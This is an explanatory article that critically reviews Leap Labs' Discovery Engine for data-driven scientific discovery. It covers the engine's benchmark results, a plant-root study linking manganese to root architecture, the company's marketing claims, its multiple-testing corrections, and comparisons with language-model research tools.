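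In the white paper *The Discovery Engine* (2025), Rumbelow, Patel and colleagues claimed that the software allows a full exploration of these possibilities, free of bias and assumptions. They said it was hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needed only hundreds of samples. The speedup depends on the method it is compared with. Leap Labs reported that its plant-biology collaborators would typically have spent months scrolling through Excel to make sense of data that the engine handled in under an hour. The use of Excel shocked an ecologist who commented on Rumbelow's 2025 essay about AI and science, because statistical software had been widely used in ecology ten years earlier.

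### From a table to a list of patterns

The user uploads a table with one row per patient, plant or measurement, and picks a target column to explain. According to Foxabbott and colleagues, the engine then works in four stages:

1. **Cleaning.** The software fills in missing values, removes duplicates and outliers, turns categories into numbers and rescales the columns.
2. **Training.** It tries several kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, and uses held-back rows to detect models that have merely memorised their data. It trains every model from scratch, because a pretrained one could bring in patterns from other data.
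3. **Pattern extraction.** It analyses the best model for combinations of conditions that go with a change in the target.
4. **Checking and reporting.** It tests the patterns against the data and reports the size of each effect. A language model then compares them with published research.

In an example on Project Awesome, crop yield was 34% above average when humidity was between 72% and 89% and wind speed was below 12 km/h. The pattern covered 847 rows, about 17% of the table.

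The extraction stage reuses the company's earlier methods. According to Leap Labs' documentation, *Disco Python SDK*, the engine scores each column's importance using hierarchical perturbation. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization*, a July 2025 plant study by Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, also lists prototypes and counterfactuals (the smallest changes to an input that would change the model's answer).

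Leap Labs calls a pattern a "discovery" if the available data strongly support it, and a "hypothesis" if the model has extrapolated beyond the data. A discovery in this sense doesn't have to be new, and it may not hold in any other dataset.

### Five published datasets

Foxabbott and colleagues, all at Leap Labs, ran the engine on data from five published papers and compared its best models with the best in each paper. In the table, R² measures how well a model predicts a quantity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

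| Dataset | Measure | Published model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C diagnosis | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Concrete strength | Error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, 4 outcomes | Mean R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone levels, 15 measures | Mean R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

The engine did worse on two of the four climate outcomes, support for climate policy (0.44 against 0.46) and willingness to share information (0.73 against 0.74). It also did worse on one of the 15 ozone measures (0.24 against 0.32). For both diseases it had a lower AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it. The gap was small for hepatitis C (0.977 against 0.990) but larger for hearing loss (0.895 against the published model's 0.947).

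The apparent twelvefold improvement in the concrete result is probably a mix-up of units. The published error is 3.26 megapascals (MPa), a unit of pressure used for concrete strength, while Foxabbott and colleagues gave theirs as 0.28 with no unit. The engine rescales columns during cleaning, and a common way to do this is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. If the engine did that to the strength column and nobody converted the error back, 0.28 means 0.28 standard deviations. That would be worse than 3.26 MPa in any dataset with a standard deviation above 11.6 MPa. In the best-known public dataset on high-performance concrete, the standard deviation is about 16.7 MPa, which would put the engine's error at about 4.7 MPa. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't explain how the engine scaled that column.

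The published model gave great weight to the concrete's age, which makes sense because concrete hardens over time, but age was not among the engine's three most important variables. Foxabbott and colleagues found this difference unsurprising because they thought their network was more accurate and had learned patterns that the published model missed. If the network was not more accurate, they need another explanation.

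The benchmark is better evidence that the engine builds good models than that it makes discoveries. The patterns shown for concrete, ozone and hearing loss agree with earlier research. Only two patterns were presented as possibly new. One concerned hepatitis C and two enzymes measured in blood tests, AST and ALP. People with ALP between 50 and 66 units per litre had a lower risk than average, but the risk rose sharply if their AST was also in the top fifth. The other concerned belief in climate change, which was especially low among people who distrusted science and lived in countries with high climate risk.

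### Manganese and the shape of roots

The best-documented finding comes from the Salk Institute, a biology research centre in California. Faizi and colleagues studied the roots of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists often use in experiments. A root system has to carry water and nutrients over short distances, but it also costs material to build. For a given set of root tips, the researchers calculated the designs that minimise

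α × (total root length) + (1 − α) × (travel distance)

where travel distance is the sum of the distances along the roots from the base of the stem to each tip. When α is 0, only travel distance matters, and the best design has a separate straight root to every tip. When α is 1, only building cost matters, and the best design is the shortest branching network that connects all the tips. The researchers then gave each real root system the α of the ideal designs it most resembled. The values were close to 0, such as 0.03 for a plant grown in soil, so the plants favoured quick transport over low cost.

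To find out what changes α, the team grew plants on agar plates under 27 combinations of nutrients and mutations and photographed them daily. This produced about 180,000 measurements of 18 root traits. For each condition, genotype and day, the engine's operators averaged the measurements from about 15 plants, which reduced the data to about 12,000 values. If each value describes one trait, the model had only about 670 rows to learn from.

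The researchers first tried the engine on total root length, which biologists understand well. It recovered known effects, such as longer roots in plants moved to low nitrogen, but missed the shortest and longest roots at either end of the experiment, where there were few data. For α, it identified the plant's age, the double mutant hy5;chl1-5, and manganese. Plants that spent five days without manganese and were then moved to a medium with plenty of it had low α values.

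The engine's own check was weak because it tested the patterns on the original dataset, including the rows that the model had learned from. A pattern that reflects chance features of those rows would tend to pass. The researchers' follow-up analysis was more convincing. They compared eight manganese treatments and found that α fell as manganese rose, with no similar trend for nitrogen, magnesium or phosphorus. Because they had set the manganese levels themselves, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation in observational data.

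They then tested a possible mechanism. Two proteins, NRAMP1 and IRT1, carry manganese into plants, so a plant without one of them might have an unusual α. Mutants lacking either protein did not differ from normal plants, which surprised the team. The experiment therefore didn't support the proposed mechanism, though other transporters may have compensated for the missing protein. The result also doesn't refute the effect of manganese in the growth medium.

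The company's marketing goes well beyond these results. In its startup entry for The AI Conference, Leap Labs claimed to have found a combination of genotype and nutrients that "dramatically improves root structures" and called this crucial for crop yield. Faizi and colleagues discussed genotype and manganese as separate factors, tested the manganese treatments on normal plants, and did not measure yield. A lower α is also not simply an improvement, because the plant has to grow more root to get shorter routes.

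Rumbelow and three Leap Labs employees were among the study's authors. Rumbelow and two of the employees declared that they held equity in the company. Wolfgang Busch, who led the work at Salk, declared that he had co-founded Cquesta, a company that works on crop roots and carbon storage.

### Claims about weather and immune cells

In the same contest entry, Leap Labs claimed to have strong evidence "disproving a foundational assumption" of meteorology. The assumption is part of Monin–Obukhov similarity theory, which scientists use to model the lowest tens of metres of the atmosphere. The theory assumes that the turbulent flows of momentum, heat and moisture are constant with height in that layer.

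The public evidence is *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery* (2025), a paper whose corresponding author works at Leap Labs. Its introduction claims less than the contest entry. It acknowledges that surface layer theory was not developed for the sea, that the theory's assumptions often fail there, and that earlier studies had reported some of the same departures. The paper uses the engine to look for conditions associated with these departures, which could be useful, but meteorologists already knew that the assumptions could fail.

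According to Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, an automated summary of an interview with Rumbelow, the assumption was untrue in 20% of coastal samples. *Characterizing Coastal Turbulence and Wind Speed Gradients Using an Anemometer Array* (2026), a study by other researchers at another site, analysed hundreds of hours of wind measurements from a coastal tower and found that the layer was not constant about 60% of the time. The two percentages don't conflict, because they come from different instruments and places, and the later study supports the general point without relying on Leap Labs.

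The immunology claim has much less supporting evidence. According to Summify's summary of the interview, Rumbelow said the engine had found new markers that predict whether T-cell receptors, the molecules immune cells use to recognise their targets, will react to a tumour. The summary does not name the markers or the dataset, and a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, found no paper on them.

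### When a pattern is wrong or misleading

Another reader of Rumbelow's essay argued that learning about the world by interpreting models assumes that the explanation describes the model accurately and that the model describes the world accurately. The reader doubted both assumptions. Rumbelow had already conceded part of this in the essay, writing that model design and data collection introduce biases and that the method depends entirely on data quality.

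The engine's design partly protects against inaccurate explanations of the model. The engine states patterns plainly, such as higher yield at a certain humidity, so anyone can check them against the rows of data, whatever the model was doing. A bad explanation might cause the engine to miss patterns, but it wouldn't make a false one pass a proper test. The company's "hypotheses" can't be checked this way because they go beyond the data.

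Checking against the rows does not help if the data are misleading. On Project Awesome, Leap Labs warns users to remove columns that restate the target. For example, if the target is profit, revenue and cost will predict it perfectly but reveal nothing new. The user has to identify such columns.

A real pattern can also have a different cause from the one it suggests. The climate survey covered 4,635 people in 55 countries, so the highest-risk tenth would be only five or six countries. Those countries may share a language, a government policy or an economic history that explains the low belief in climate change. The engine cannot separate these explanations using the same survey. Foxabbott and colleagues cited studies from Canada and Australia that are consistent with the pattern and called for more research.

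Gomes (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery*, argues that purely data-driven methods have intrinsic limits and that AI should also reason from scientific principles. Leap Labs leaves those principles out of the search so that existing beliefs don't obscure unexpected patterns. The engine can therefore find patterns that contradict textbooks, but the search doesn't rule out physically impossible ones.

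### Correcting for the number of patterns tried

A search through thousands of patterns will find some that look real by chance. Researchers often accept a result if its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large when no real effect exists, is below 5%. If the engine tested 1,000 patterns and none were real, about 50 would still pass this threshold. If there were also 20 real patterns and all passed, about 50 of the 70 reported findings would be false.

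The ecologist who was shocked by the Excel remark also asked how Leap Labs dealt with this. Foxabbott and colleagues reported p-values for their patterns but mentioned no correction for the number of patterns tried. The white paper's abstract doesn't mention one either, though abstracts rarely include such detail.

The current product does correct for testing many patterns. It trains models on part of the data, tests the extracted patterns on the rest, and adjusts the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With 1,000 patterns and a 5% target, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0005 for the tenth, and 0.05 for the largest. The procedure finds the largest p-value below its limit, then accepts that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about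 5% of the accepted patterns should be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. If none of the 1,000 patterns were real, the procedure would usually accept nothing.

This is a big improvement on the check in the root study, but the 5% applies to the whole list. The example code in *Disco Python SDK* keeps only the patterns that are significant and labelled "novel". Suppose 100 patterns pass, five of them are false, and 80 of the true ones confirm published research. The other 20 are labelled novel and include all five false patterns, so a quarter of the novel findings are false. Customers want novel findings most, but these are the most likely to be wrong, so they need a test on new data.

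### Rumbelow's case against language models

In the 2025 essay, Rumbelow argued against building automated science on published papers. AI tools for searching the literature were only 80–90% accurate, and software that extracts facts from papers typically made errors about 10% of the time. These errors compound, so three facts in a chain, each with a 90% chance of being right, are all correct only 73% of the time. Rumbelow also worried that language models trained on unreliable papers would flood science with convincing but false ones, but acknowledged that the models might improve.

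The essay itself included a strong counterexample, in which a literature full of errors was still good enough to suggest what to test. The company BenevolentAI used a map of facts from the literature to find existing drugs that might treat covid. It found 378 candidates, and one of them, baricitinib, reduced deaths in trials.

Newer systems also weaken the contrast between language models that read papers and models that learn from data. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific announced in November 2025, uses language models to write and run code on a dataset, search the literature and propose new hypotheses for up to 12 hours. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. That leaves too many errors to accept a report without checking, as Rumbelow would have predicted, but Kosmos does work directly with data.

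AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to Leap Labs' product because it also starts without a question from the user. A language model proposes hypotheses, tests them on the data and looks for results that change its predictions. The institute says that in work with oncologists on breast cancer data, the system found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in the gene TP53 than chance would predict. The developers also report that experts found two-thirds of its discoveries surprising. A surprising result can still be false, so this does not show that the system is more reliable than the Discovery Engine.

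Leap Labs' own comparison is similarly limited. The company says on Project Awesome that it tested 18 data analysis tools on a dataset with known patterns, and that only Disco, its current version of the engine, found them all. Testing against known patterns is sensible because the results can be checked, but Leap Labs sells Disco and ran the test on a single dataset. A tool that finds every real pattern may also report many false ones.

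The engine now also depends on the literature, because it checks whether a pattern is novel by searching published papers. If it misses a paper, an old finding can look new. Rumbelow now also presents language models as users of the engine. In the interview that Summify covers, she said that models such as Claude tend to hallucinate and overgeneralise when they analyse raw scientific data alone, but do much better with the engine as a tool. To test that claim fairly, Leap Labs would have to compare a language model using Disco with the same model using free statistical software.
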